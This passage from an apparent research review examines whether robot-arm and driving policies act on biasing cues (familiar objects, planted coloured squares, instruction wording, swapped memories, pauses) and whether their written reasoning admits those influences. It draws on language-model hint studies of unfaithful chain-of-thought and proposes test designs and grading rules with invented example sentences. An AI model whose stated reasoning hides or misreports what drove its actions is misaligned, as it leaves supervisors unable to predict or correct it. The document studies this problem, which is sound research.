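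Crowding can affect how well a robot arm performs. *What Matters, When?* (2026) tested ACT, a policy that learns from demonstrations but isn't a VLA. With three competing objects of matching colour on the table, it picked the correct object only 39.2% of the time. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time and nearly always placed it correctly. Because the competitors mostly affected the choice of object, tests should score which object the arm picks.

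Later in a task, the arm's own position becomes a cue. In *DeRail* (2026), researchers changed the instruction to "remain still" when an arm was partway to a bowl. The arm tended to continue the familiar movement, even when much of the surrounding scene was removed from the image. The view of the gripper and the nearby object seemed to matter most.

### Trials on real arms

These habits also appear outside simulation. *When Vision Overrides Language* trained π0.5 on a real arm, with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and at most one of each alternative task. One scene had three identical white cups, and most of the training was on the middle one. The arm touched the left cup in 2 of 10 trials when asked for it, and the right cup in 3 of 10.

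*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a benchmark that changes familiar tasks in several ways, and uses it to test π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5. The researchers inferred each policy's reasoning from its movements and didn't grade any written text.

One simulated task used a red object and a blue one. In training, reaching for the red object meant moving down. In one layout, GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time when told "top" or "bottom". In another, with the red object on top, it chose correctly only 5% of the time when told "red" or "blue". The word "red" seemed to trigger a downward movement wherever the object was.

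Another task was to pack a burger and then fries. Every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, so whenever only one was left, the fries came next. When the researchers started with one burger, the policies skipped it and went for the fries.

This would make an interesting cue for a policy that writes reasoning, because "the burger is packed, so the fries are next" would sound sensible but be false. But people might disagree about whether the cue is irrelevant, since counting the burgers is a reasonable way for a policy with no memory of earlier steps to judge its progress.

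Similar-looking objects had a less consistent effect. When a red block replaced a red apple, the policies often grasped the block, though π0.5 rejected it in 85% of trials. On a cluttered desk with a new layout, all three policies often picked up things that weren't rubbish, such as a computer mouse.

The real-arm trials used π0.5, trained on 100 demonstrations of putting a lemon, or a lemon and a mangosteen, into a basket. With the mangosteen missing, the arm packed the lemon and then grasped at the air where the mangosteen usually was. With the lemon already in the basket, the arm often froze instead of moving on to the mangosteen. The study gives no counts for these outcomes, so we can't tell how large the effects were or how much the arm varied between identical runs.

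Tablecloth colour was another possible cue in the training set-up. The cloth was blue in every demonstration of the lemon task and green in every demonstration of the two-fruit task. An experimenter could swap the cloths to test whether the policy had learned to use their colour.

### A coloured square that identified the task

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) planted a cue of this kind. Of the robot-arm experiments, theirs seems the most similar to the tests that plant hints for language models.

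In the first test, OpenVLA-OFT received instructions that conflicted with the scene. The LIBERO-Goal tasks all share one scene, so only the instruction indicates which task to do, and the policy carried out the new instruction in 97% of runs. Each LIBERO-Object task has its own arrangement of objects, and there the policy almost always did the scene's original task, following the new instruction in at most 1% of runs.

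On the same LIBERO-Object tasks, π0.5 followed the instruction in 28% of runs, did the original task in 30% and did neither in 42%. The habit of going to a remembered place may explain many of the runs in which it did neither. It may also explain some of the successes, if the requested object happened to be in its usual place.

The contrast between the two sets of tasks suggested that a policy stops using the instruction when the image already identifies the task. To test this, the researchers trained OpenVLA twice on the same 428 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. For one version, they painted a 32-pixel-wide square in the top-left corner of every 256-pixel main camera image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. They added no squares for the other version.

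They then used squares whose colour stood for a different task from the one in the instruction. The policy followed the instruction in 92% of 450 runs, against 93% for the version trained without squares. If the policy had learned to use the square, it should often have done the task that the colour stood for.

In a more telling comparison, the researchers made the instruction unreadable, so the square was the only reliable sign of the task. The policy did the task matching the square in only 7% to 8% of runs, compared with 3% to 6% for the version trained without squares. Removing the square, or switching it to match the instruction, changed no result by more than 5 percentage points.

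So the policy never learned to use the square, even though the square identified the task in every training image. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to OpenVLA's ability to use instructions before this training. The instruction was enough to predict the right movements, which left little pressure to learn a second signal. They tried only one kind of square, on one policy, so a larger mark or longer training might give a different result.

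The kind of planted cue that sways a language model evidently doesn't always affect a robot arm. A black square in only a few worked examples swayed GPT-3.5, while a coloured square in 52,042 training images barely affected OpenVLA. Because the square had so little effect, any reasoning OpenVLA had written would have been correct to leave it out. To test whether a policy's stated reasoning mentions the cues that influence it, an experimenter would do better to start with something that already affects how the arm moves, such as a familiar object.

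### Did anyone grade the reasoning?

| Study | Arm policies | Setting | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 | Simulation | None reported or scored |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, TurboVLA, π0-FAST, π0, π0.5 | Simulation | None reported or scored |
| *When Vision Overrides Language* | Mainly OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5 | Simulation and real arm | None reported or scored |
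| *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* | π0.5, GR00T-N1.6, Being-H0.5 | Simulation and real arm | None reported or scored |
| Xie and Alanwar | OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 | Simulation | None reported or scored |

The closest study that grades a robot arm's written reasoning is *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They ran DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes out its reasoning, on LIBERO-Plus scenes with changed textures, lighting and distractors. Claude Opus 5 judged 996 pieces of reasoning for each of four kinds of claim. It marked 94.4% correct on which object was involved, 82.2% on where things were, 69.3% on whether the gripper was holding something and 68.8% on what to do next.

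These grades measure whether the text is true and its proposed action suitable, but not whether it reports what influenced the arm. "The cream cheese is on the left, so pick it up" could pass even if a distractor then drew the arm to the right. The judge would probably mark an honest admission such as "I'm picking up the bowl because it's the usual object here" incorrect, because it proposes the wrong action.

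A fixed format makes some claims easier to check. The policy in *CoTinyVLA* (2026) fills in set fields, and its entry for the gripper matched the robot's own sensors in 82.7% of cases. But if the format has no field for why the policy chose an object, the policy may fail to mention a biasing cue only because of the format.

### Completing the test with a familiar object

The familiar-object experiment is the easiest to turn into a full biasing-cue test. Its cue already has a large effect, and because the cue points to a wrong object, it is easy to recognise when the robot follows it.

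The test first needs the addition of a policy that writes reasoning. DeepThinkVLA is a reasonable choice because it already performs LIBERO tasks, though the experimenter would have to confirm that familiar objects also draw its arm toward them. Studies disagree about how much its text controls its movements. Trinh and colleagues found that its success depended on which objects the text named, while Karnik and colleagues saw little change in success when they corrected the text. In either case, the test can measure whether the text mentions a familiar object's influence.

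Each scene would need three versions: one with every object present, one without the familiar object, and one without an unrelated object of similar size. The third version would show how much the arm benefits from a less crowded table. The cued action would be the gripper first closing at the familiar object's location, even when the object is absent, because arms sometimes grasp at missing objects. Subtracting the rate of this action without the object from the rate with it would then separate the object's effect from the arm's tendency to go to that spot.

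The second addition is a grading rule. Suppose the instruction asks for a box, the familiar object is a bowl, and the arm goes to the bowl. The example sentences below are invented.

| Reasoning before the arm moves | Grade |
|---|---|
| "I'm picking up the bowl because it's the usual object here." | Admission |
| "The box is next to the bowl. Pick up the box." | Mention only |
| "Pick up the box." | No mention |
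| "The task is to pick up the bowl." | Mention only, counted separately |

The last sentence needs a separate count because it reveals a problem without mentioning the bowl's influence. Anyone who compared it with the instruction could stop the arm in time, but the second and third sentences would give a reader no warning.

The grader should score the text written before the arm first moves, and give any later text a separate score.

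The third addition is to repeat the runs. Ten starting positions for each of 15 tasks would give 150 matched pairs, enough under Abbas and Seraj's assumptions to detect a shift of about 13 points, roughly half the loss that the familiar object caused in the earlier policies. Repeating every run with a second random seed would measure the noise floor. If the policy always chooses its most likely words and movements, a new seed changes nothing, so the experimenter should vary the starting positions slightly instead.

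Reusing a seed does not always reproduce a run. Zhang and colleagues repeated 400 runs on a second machine with the same seed, and every repeat matched the original on whether the arm reached the requested object. Abbas and Seraj's repeats were far less consistent, so each laboratory needs to check whether its own set-up reproduces runs.

With three versions of each scene and two seeds, the test would take 900 runs, fewer than the 1,509 scenes on which Karnik and colleagues ran the same policy. If DeepThinkVLA went for the familiar object about 60% of the time, as π0.5 did in similar scenes, the 300 runs with every object present would give about 180 pieces of reasoning to grade for admissions.

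## Do wording and earlier episodes move the action unnoticed?

Cues can also reach a robot through the wording of its instruction and its memory of past events. In experiments, both kinds of cue have changed what robot arms do, sometimes in every run. But no study of either kind seems to have also checked whether the robot's stated reasoning mentioned the cue's influence.

### Rewordings that break a policy

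*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies on 4,092 paraphrases of the instructions for the LIBERO-Goal tasks, which a policy can tell apart only by the instruction. The paraphrases lowered the policies' success rates by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points.

Replacing an object's usual name with a synonym, such as "range" for "stove", lowered success the most, by 20 to 51 points. Indirect requests also lowered success. The researchers call one group of these requests "hints", but unlike the hints in language-model tests, sentences such as "The stove is still off" don't suggest a wrong answer.

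*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released systems on the same rewordings. Success rates were 96.5% to 98.1% on the standard LIBERO tasks and 51.2% to 82.2% on the reworded ones. The two studies' results for π0.5 are close, at 71.4% and 71.3%. The ranking of the six systems changed on a different set of rewordings. Cosmos Policy came second on that set but fifth on LIBERO-Para, so a single score for sensitivity to wording could be misleading.

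Changing a single word in an instruction can change what a policy does. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), Watts and Cui report that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in 100% of runs when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. For its predecessor, π0, adding "purple" before "eggplant" raised the success rate by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

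Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrases on π0.5. On tasks from the policy's training, 44% of pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 points. On other tasks only 5% did, which is about what chance alone could produce. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The policy seems to depend on exact wording mainly where it has learned particular phrases.

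The evidence above doesn't show that wording biases a policy. A phrase like "hot plate" works as a biasing cue only if it reliably sends the arm to some other object. If the arm freezes or wanders instead, the phrase has disrupted the policy without steering it. A success rate can't distinguish these outcomes because both count as failures.

Kim and colleagues provide partial evidence by comparing the gripper's path in failed runs with the average successful path. In 80% to 96% of failures, the path strayed further from that average than in any successful run. They conclude that the policies misidentified the task rather than merely executing it badly. But the distance from the average path doesn't show which object the arm went to, and they don't report this.

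Watts and Cui removed eight of 23 sets of phrases for π0.5 because the less successful wording was ambiguous, as when "bottle" could mean more than one object in the scene. That was sensible for measuring sensitivity to wording, but the removed sets may include some of the most useful cases for a biasing-cue test, where it would help to know whether the arm went to the other bottle.

### Instructions that the policy hardly uses

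Other studies seem to show the opposite problem, that instructions have too little effect on the action. Zhou and colleagues found that policies behaved the same way when the instruction was a meaningless string, and *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) concludes that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

The results are compatible if policies stop using the instruction when the scene already identifies the task, as Xie and Alanwar's experiments suggested. Jiang and colleagues either replaced the object names in an instruction with random nouns or replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. They still counted a run as a success if the arm completed the original task. The table gives their success rates for π0.5. The second column draws on Trinh and colleagues' analysis of the tasks.

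| LIBERO tasks | What the instruction has to supply | Original | Random nouns | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The goal itself | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Object | Which object to move | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Long | Little, because the scene fixes the task | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |

Random nouns made little difference outside the Goal tasks. Even with an unrelated sentence, the arm completed the original task in at least about two-thirds of runs on the other three task sets. GR00T N1.7 showed the same pattern with larger drops.

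Neither replacement is a biasing cue, since neither favours a particular action. When Jiang and colleagues instead named a different object from the same scene, π0.5 on a real arm went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials and the original one in 80.8%, similar to the results in simulation. A cue in the instruction can't have much effect if the policy hardly uses the instruction, so a test of wording should use something like the Goal tasks.

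Trinh and colleagues ran the closest experiment on a policy that writes reasoning. They swapped the object names in DeepThinkVLA's instructions, changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". The policy's reasoning then named the wrong object too, and success fell by about 86 points. They measured success, not whether the reasoning mentioned the influence of the changed wording. That influence was hardly hidden, since the instruction is supposed to determine the object and the reasoning repeated the swapped name.

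*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested the same policy with altered images, reasoning and movements, but deliberately left the instruction unchanged, so we don't know what DeepThinkVLA would write when a synonym in the instruction makes it fail. A sentence such as "I can't find a hot plate" would help a person fix the problem, but it would report a misunderstanding, not a bias.

### A suggestion in the instruction

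The direct counterpart of a text hint would be a suggestion in the robot's instruction, such as "Put the cup in either bin. The last operator used the left bin." No published study seems to have included one.

This would be harder than with a language model because the extra sentence makes the instruction unfamiliar. The results on rewording show that this could make the policy fail, whether or not the sentence also steers the policy's action. The comparison instruction therefore needs a neutral sentence of about the same length, such as "The last operator used one of the bins."

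The experimenter should also count the runs in which the arm reaches neither bin. Suppose the arm uses each bin in 50 of 100 runs with the neutral sentence. With the suggestion, it uses the left bin in 45 runs, the right bin in 15 and neither in 40. The cue effect is −5 percentage points, which suggests no bias toward the left bin, yet three-quarters of the runs that reached a bin went left. The suggestion may have steered the arm left while also causing some runs to fail, or it may only have caused failures, more often in runs that would have gone right. Reporting only one of these figures would hide this ambiguity.

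Grading the reasoning also takes some care, because embodied chain-of-thought policies begin by restating the task and could automatically copy the suggestion into their text. The example sentences below are invented.

| Reasoning before the arm moves left | Grade |
|---|---|
| "The last operator used the left bin, so I'll do the same." | Admission |
| "Task: use either bin; the last operator used the left. The left bin is closer, so I'll use it." | Mention only |
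| "The left bin is closer, so I'll use it." | No mention |

### Memory from the wrong episode

An episode is one attempt at a task. Some policies store what happened earlier in the current episode, which they may need to finish it. A robot could also carry over records of finished episodes, which often shouldn't affect what it does next. An experimenter has to distinguish the two, because using history from the current episode is usually correct.

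Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested the first kind. In one simulated task, the arm picks up a block from a tray and later has to return it to the same tray. By then both candidate trays are empty, so the camera image doesn't show where the block came from, and the policy has to rely on memory.

The researchers interrupted two policies, Mem-0 and BridgeVLA++, partway through the task and replaced only their stored history. When they put back each policy's own history, BridgeVLA++ succeeded in 48 of 48 continuations and Mem-0 in 47 of 48. When they inserted the history of an episode with the opposite target, both policies went to that episode's target in all 48 continuations, so none succeeded.

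This is a clear case of steering, since the direction of the change was predictable every time. Erasing Mem-0's memory instead produced a much weaker pull towards the other tray. But the inserted history isn't strictly a biasing cue. Although it came from another episode, it replaced the memory that the task requires. The policy had no other way to find the right tray, so following the history was the correct response, even though the information was false.

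The study did not include either policy's reasoning. If one of the policies had written "The block came from the left tray, so I'm returning it there", it would have been wrong about where the block came from but would have correctly reported what influenced its action. A grader that checks only whether statements are true would mark the sentence wrong, while a grader that checks whether the policy admits the influence should accept it.

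A second experiment shows why the direction of a change matters. Zhang, Xiang and Chen constructed pairs of legitimate histories that led to exactly the same present moment, then compared Mem-0's next movements. On the task of returning the block, the movement changed in all 64 pairs. The policy chose the correct tray 72.9% of the time, but in only 20 pairs was it correct for both histories with every random seed. On a task of swapping two blocks, the movement changed in all 24 pairs, but the chosen tray never changed. Measuring only how far the path moved would have shown an effect of memory in every pair.

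They also varied which of two mirror-image detours the arm had taken earlier, a detail that shouldn't affect its choice. Mem-0 chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one detour and 75.7% after the other. This is some evidence that irrelevant history doesn't always bias a policy, though the test covered only those two routes.

The effects were much weaker on a real two-armed robot. When the researchers swapped the histories, the arm's direction followed the swap in only 3 of 16 comparisons. Changing the random seed moved the joints about nine times as far as changing the memory did, so a test on this robot would need many repeats to detect the effect of a cue in its history.

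### Pauses that count as progress

A policy can also misuse its history. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026), Zhang and An studied a simulated arm that must pick up and place a cube a set number of times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 time-stamped images spread evenly over the episode. In training demonstrations of this task, elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy.

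The researchers made the arm stop twice for five seconds. Success fell from 47 of 50 episodes to 16, and on a similar task, carrying a cube back and forth, it fell from 44 to 10. In nearly all the failures, the arm pressed the button too early. On the first task, all 16 successes came from episodes with only one repetition, where the first opportunity to press was the right one.

They then repeated the pauses but kept the images of them out of the policy's memory. Success returned to within three episodes of the original level, so the interruption itself wasn't the cause. In another test, they removed the pauses and changed only the time stamps. When the stamps ran 1.5 times too fast, success on the first task fell to 18, and every failure was an early press. When they ran at half speed, the arm made extra repetitions.

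Of the history experiments, this one comes closest to the part of a biasing-cue test that checks whether the cue changes the action. Although the pause is part of the current episode, the task gives the policy no reason to take it into account, and the pause favours one particular action. The hidden pause provides a well-matched control.

Zhang and An did not score any reasoning. Reasoning that mentioned the pause's effect might read "I'm pressing the button because enough time has passed." Reasoning that omitted it might read "The cube has been placed three times, so press the button", after only two placements. A person watching the arm could catch that error by counting, but the text would not show that the pause had caused it.

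The researchers trained another version of the policy without time stamps, and pauses still cut its success to 21 of 50 on the first task because images of the pause filled part of its memory. They don't know which feature of those images the policy used, so a strict grader could ask for too much. It would be fair to accept any sentence that gives the pause or its length as the cause.

One policy in the comparison stored its progress as written subgoals. On the first task, it was unaffected by pauses and by a similar disturbance in which the wrist rolled back and forth, so there was no influence that its text could have left out. On the second task, it succeeded in only one of 50 episodes even without a disturbance, so we can't use that result to judge bias.

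### Finished episodes

*RoboMME-Interference* (Rathi, 2026) tested whether finished sessions interfere with a new task. Each policy received a recorded demonstration that it needed for the task, followed by zero, one, three or seven unrelated sessions. The best policy's success rate fell from 45.3% with no unrelated sessions to 19.3% with seven, about the same as its 18.2% with no history at all.

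The unrelated sessions appear to have kept the policy from using the useful one. When Rathi added a step to select the session most similar to the robot's current view, the success rate with seven unrelated sessions rose to 44.7%. The extra history had made the policy lose track of its place, but it hadn't biased the arm towards any particular action.

Rathi deliberately took all the unrelated sessions from other kinds of task, because a session from the same kind might have contradicted the demonstration and made the results hard to interpret. A biasing-cue test would need sessions from the same kind of task. For example, the robot's memory could contain seven finished sessions in which the cup went into the left bin, and the new instruction could state that either bin is fine. The comparison would be seven sessions in which the cup went into a third bin that is no longer there. Balasubramanian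 and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they put solved examples with a consistent cue before a question about an image.

Three of the systems Rathi tested write subgoals after looking through the history, and one of them did best with seven unrelated sessions, at 26.0%. Rathi scored only task completion, and the released data includes outcomes and step counts but not the subgoal text. Like TacitVLA's notes, subgoals have no obvious place for a reason, so testing whether a policy admits the influence of earlier sessions would require one that both remembers them and explains its choices.

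## Does silence about a cue mean the reasoning is unfaithful?

When a cue changes a robot's action and the stated reasoning doesn't mention it, the test doesn't show how the cue changed the action. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. Researchers can observe that a model changed its answer without mentioning the hint, but if they conclude that it chose the answer first and wrote the reasoning afterwards, they are making an inference.

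In the earlier example, the arm favours the left bin because of a sticker, but its text mentions only distance. The policy may not have recognised the sticker as something it could name. The sticker may have influenced the choice of bin through the text or directly. The policy may also have been trained on labels that never give this kind of reason. Several of these could be true at once.

### The policy may not recognise the cue

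A bright patch can change a vision network's output even if nothing in the network represents "a sticker on the left bin". The policy then has nothing to report. The evidence for this in robots is indirect. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj damaged Alpamayo-R1's camera images, its planned path often changed while its stated reasoning stayed identical, and a policy wouldn't normally list a blur as an object. But such damage affects the whole image, so it's weak evidence about whether a policy would overlook a sticker.

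One way to find out whether a model deliberately left out a cue is to ask it afterwards. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers asked a language model after each answer whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. When the model had not mentioned the hint in its answer, they counted the silence as a failure of perception if it then denied seeing the hint, and as a deliberate omission if it confirmed seeing it.

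Acknowledging the hint when asked doesn't show that a model left it out deliberately. The hint is still in the conversation when the question arrives, so the model may notice it only then. Robot policies' answers about causes are also unreliable. In *CausalDriveBench*, Alpamayo-1.5 correctly answered 36.9% of questions about what does and doesn't affect a car's behaviour, while guessing would have scored 45.8%. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which may explain part of the shortfall. Most of the driving models also tended to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes, so a policy might name the sticker as a cause when asked, whether or not it had any effect.

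The control question "Which bin has a sticker on it?" avoids some of this, as long as the sticker is on each side equally often.

The experimenter can also check what the policy is responding to without asking it questions. If the sticker shows a car, the experimenter can scramble the picture so that it is unrecognisable but has the same colours and size. If the arm still goes left as often, the policy is probably responding to colour or brightness. A fair grader would then accept "the left side is brighter" as disclosing the sticker's influence.

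Even if a policy doesn't recognise the sticker that influenced its action, reasoning that mentions only distance is unfaithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because it misreports how the policy reached that action. But prompting such a policy to disclose more of its reasons would achieve little.

### The cue may work through the text

A cue can also shape the reasoning without appearing in it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) traced this effect in DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model. The model answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and 100 times without. The researchers kept 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

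They then pasted the first sentence of that reasoning under the same question, with the hint removed, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible.

The hint seems to have influenced many small decisions about what to recall and whether to reconsider. Across all the collected reasoning, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

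Some of the pull towards the hinted answer may not come from the hint. The researchers chose reasoning that had ended at that answer, and such reasoning would make the model more likely to give it even if it had got there by chance. Still, the gradual increase shows that the bias wasn't confined to a final sentence stating the answer.

Macar and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B screened job applicants, changing only the name on a CV changed which arguments the model tended to write. Some of these arguments, such as calling the applicant overqualified, strongly favoured rejection. Similarly, a sticker could make a policy more likely to describe the left bin first, then to consider its distance, then to call it closer. All of these sentences could be true, and the arm could really be acting on them.

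### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a cue doesn't by itself make reasoning unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across a huge number of internal values, so any summary in a few sentences has to omit something, even if everything in it is accurate.

To support this, they tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning in cases where small language models had followed a hint without mentioning it. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model that had followed a black-square cue. So the reasoning affected some answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

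They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the text. With P as the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are:

direct effect = P(hint, original text) − P(no hint, original text)

effect through the text = P(no hint, hinted text) − P(no hint, original text)

The original text is what the model wrote without the hint, and the hinted text is what it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect through the text was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger than the effect through the text when a data tag gave the answer, but generally smaller when the cue was black squares. The result for black squares matters here because they are the most similar of the three cues to a sticker. Some of the transplanted texts probably stated the answer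 outright, so the effect through the text may not come entirely from the argument.

Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They drew 128 responses to each question and calculated how likely it was that at least one of several hint-following responses would mention the hint. This probability rose with the number of responses, which they take as a sign that the models were leaving things out rather than being unfaithful. With 16 responses, it reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B when the hint was a professor's opinion. But it stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and it barely rose when the hints were black squares or data tags.

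The chance of at least one mention never falls as the number of attempts grows. If each response independently mentioned the professor 13% of the time, 16 responses would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but someone who read only one response would still see no mention 87% of the time. A robot acts on one piece of reasoning at a time, so the rate for single responses is the relevant one.

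Their automated judge's labels matched human labels 80% of the time, but it detected only 31% of the real mentions of the hint. They therefore repeated the tests of whether the answer depended on the reasoning, using only responses with no hint-related words, and reached the same conclusions.

The main reply to their argument is that incomplete reasoning can still mislead. Suppose "the left bin is closer" is true and the arm acts on it. A reader would expect the arm to keep favouring the left bin after someone peels off the sticker, and would often be wrong. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) treats such incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness. One of its measures is whether an explanation helps an independent predictor forecast the model's answer to a related question. This standard suits a robot's supervisor, who needs to know what the robot will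 do when the scene changes.

Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests usefully measure whether a model reports a known influence, and don't claim that all reasoning is faithful. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call an omission. A silent failure shows that the text gave no warning about the cue, but more evidence is needed to call the stated reason false or irrelevant to the action.

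A robot experiment could get that evidence by combining each scene with each text. The figures below are invented.

| Scene | Source of the text | Arm chooses the left bin |
|---|---|---|
| No sticker | Runs without the sticker | 50% |
| No sticker | Runs with the sticker | 70% |
| Sticker | Runs without the sticker | 60% |
| Sticker | Runs with the sticker | 80% |

Here the sticker's effect through the text is 20 percentage points and its direct effect is 10. In real results, the two effects may not add up exactly to the total. The experimenter should use texts that don't mention the sticker, including those from runs in which the arm went right, since choosing only texts that led left would exaggerate their effect. The inserted text should also stop before it names a movement and leave the policy to write the rest, because otherwise the words "move left" could account for the whole result.

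### The text may not drive the action

In the same experiment, swapping the text might not change the action. The text would then describe the action without influencing it, however sensible it sounded. Agreement between the text and the action can't rule this out, as *VLADriveBench* shows with ORION and the Alpamayo models in a driving simulator.

The researchers first checked whether the text and the car's planned speed agreed about speeding up, holding steady or slowing down. For ORION, they agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo-1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% as the car approached another car stopped in its lane. The researchers attribute such drops to timing, because the car had often braked to a crawl while the text still called for slowing down.

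The researchers then replaced the text. As a control, they reinserted each policy's own text, which left the path essentially unchanged. Next, they took text from a moment when ORION had braked and inserted it at every step along an empty street.

| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a moment of braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
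| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text that slowed the car recommended maintaining speed. Texts about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made ORION plan a longer path. When the simulated car drove with the pedestrian text in place throughout, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second.

ORION's path therefore responds to the words but not to their meaning. The text and the action usually agree because both respond to the same images. If a billboard made ORION drift and its text gave traffic as the reason, correcting the text probably wouldn't correct the steering.

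Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. A sentence about a stopped car shortened its planned path over two seconds by 0.39 metres, and one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08. The text could also override the camera input. When it described the road as clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. A policy's text may therefore affect its actions when a cue is faint but not when the cue dominates the picture.

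### Why do studies of Alpamayo-1.5 disagree?

*CausalDriveBench* found no such effect in a test on one scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. The researchers replaced the text with five incompatible versions, including ones describing an emergency stop for a red light and left and right turns. Alpamayo-1.5's planned path stayed the same, even when they hid the camera images and the car's recent motion. OpenREAD, another driving policy, began to respond to the text once they hid the images.

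The choice of images may explain part of the conflict. *VLADriveBench* used computer-generated images, which Alpamayo had not been trained on, and warns that this probably weakened the influence of vision and exaggerated that of the text. *CausalDriveBench* used photographs of real streets. But weaker vision can't explain why the text had no effect when there were no images.

A technical fault could explain the result in *CausalDriveBench*, because an inserted sentence can affect the trajectory only if it changes the internal states that the trajectory network receives. *VLADriveBench* confirmed that its method reproduced those states exactly when it reinserted the policy's own text, but *CausalDriveBench* describes no comparable check. The *CausalDriveBench* result is also based on how the paths looked when plotted for a single scene.

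Other evidence suggests that the text has some effect. Manalu and colleagues found a modest effect on real driving footage. Karnik and colleagues give an example in which Alpamayo-1.5's text called for crossing on a green light that applied only to traffic going straight. When the text instead called for stopping at the yellow left-turn arrow, the car slowed down, and the average distance between the recorded path and the best of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02. The text probably influences Alpamayo-1.5, by an amount that varies with the scene.

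### Why do studies of DeepThinkVLA disagree?

Karnik and colleagues used a method called TRUST on DeepThinkVLA, a policy that controls a robot arm. A separate model scores the policy's reasoning as it is written and, when an error looks likely, shifts the choice of the next word. The share of correct claims rose from 69.3% to 90.2% for whether the gripper was holding something, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for what to do next. But the arm's success rate barely changed, going from 78.86% without the corrections to 78.26% with them.

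The movements help explain why. Most of the policy's uncorrected texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 millimetres in the rest. Some of the texts may have described a grasp that the arm wasn't yet in position to make, but this wouldn't explain why the gripper sometimes moved the opposite way.

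On a separate set of 100 episodes, the policy succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These differences could be due to chance. Changing the text changed many individual gripper commands, but not in the direction the new text called for.

Trinh and colleagues seem to show the opposite for the same policy. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning, or both on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, where only language can specify the goal.

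| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | Policy's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | Text the policy writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Supplying the right text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, and all ten tasks improved. Some of the gain may come from removing the wrong text, and a test with no text could have measured how much. But the inserted text was the only input that still named the right goal, so its content must have contributed to the gain.

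The studies conflict less than they seem to. Karnik and colleagues always gave the policy a correct instruction, so it could find the goal without the reasoning. Only about a quarter of their 1,509 episodes were Goal tasks. In an earlier set of runs, Trinh and colleagues found that wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points on Goal tasks but by only 3 to 6 on the other three task sets. TRUST also could do little to improve object names, because nearly all were already correct. It mostly corrected claims about the gripper and the next step, which may have less influence on the arm.

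The two sets of results still conflict somewhat. Karnik and colleagues also deliberately changed the object names in their 100 episodes, and the success rate hardly moved, with a plausible range from a 5-point fall to a 7-point rise. If those episodes were spread evenly over the four sets of tasks, Trinh and colleagues' figures would predict a fall of about 8 points, which is outside that range.

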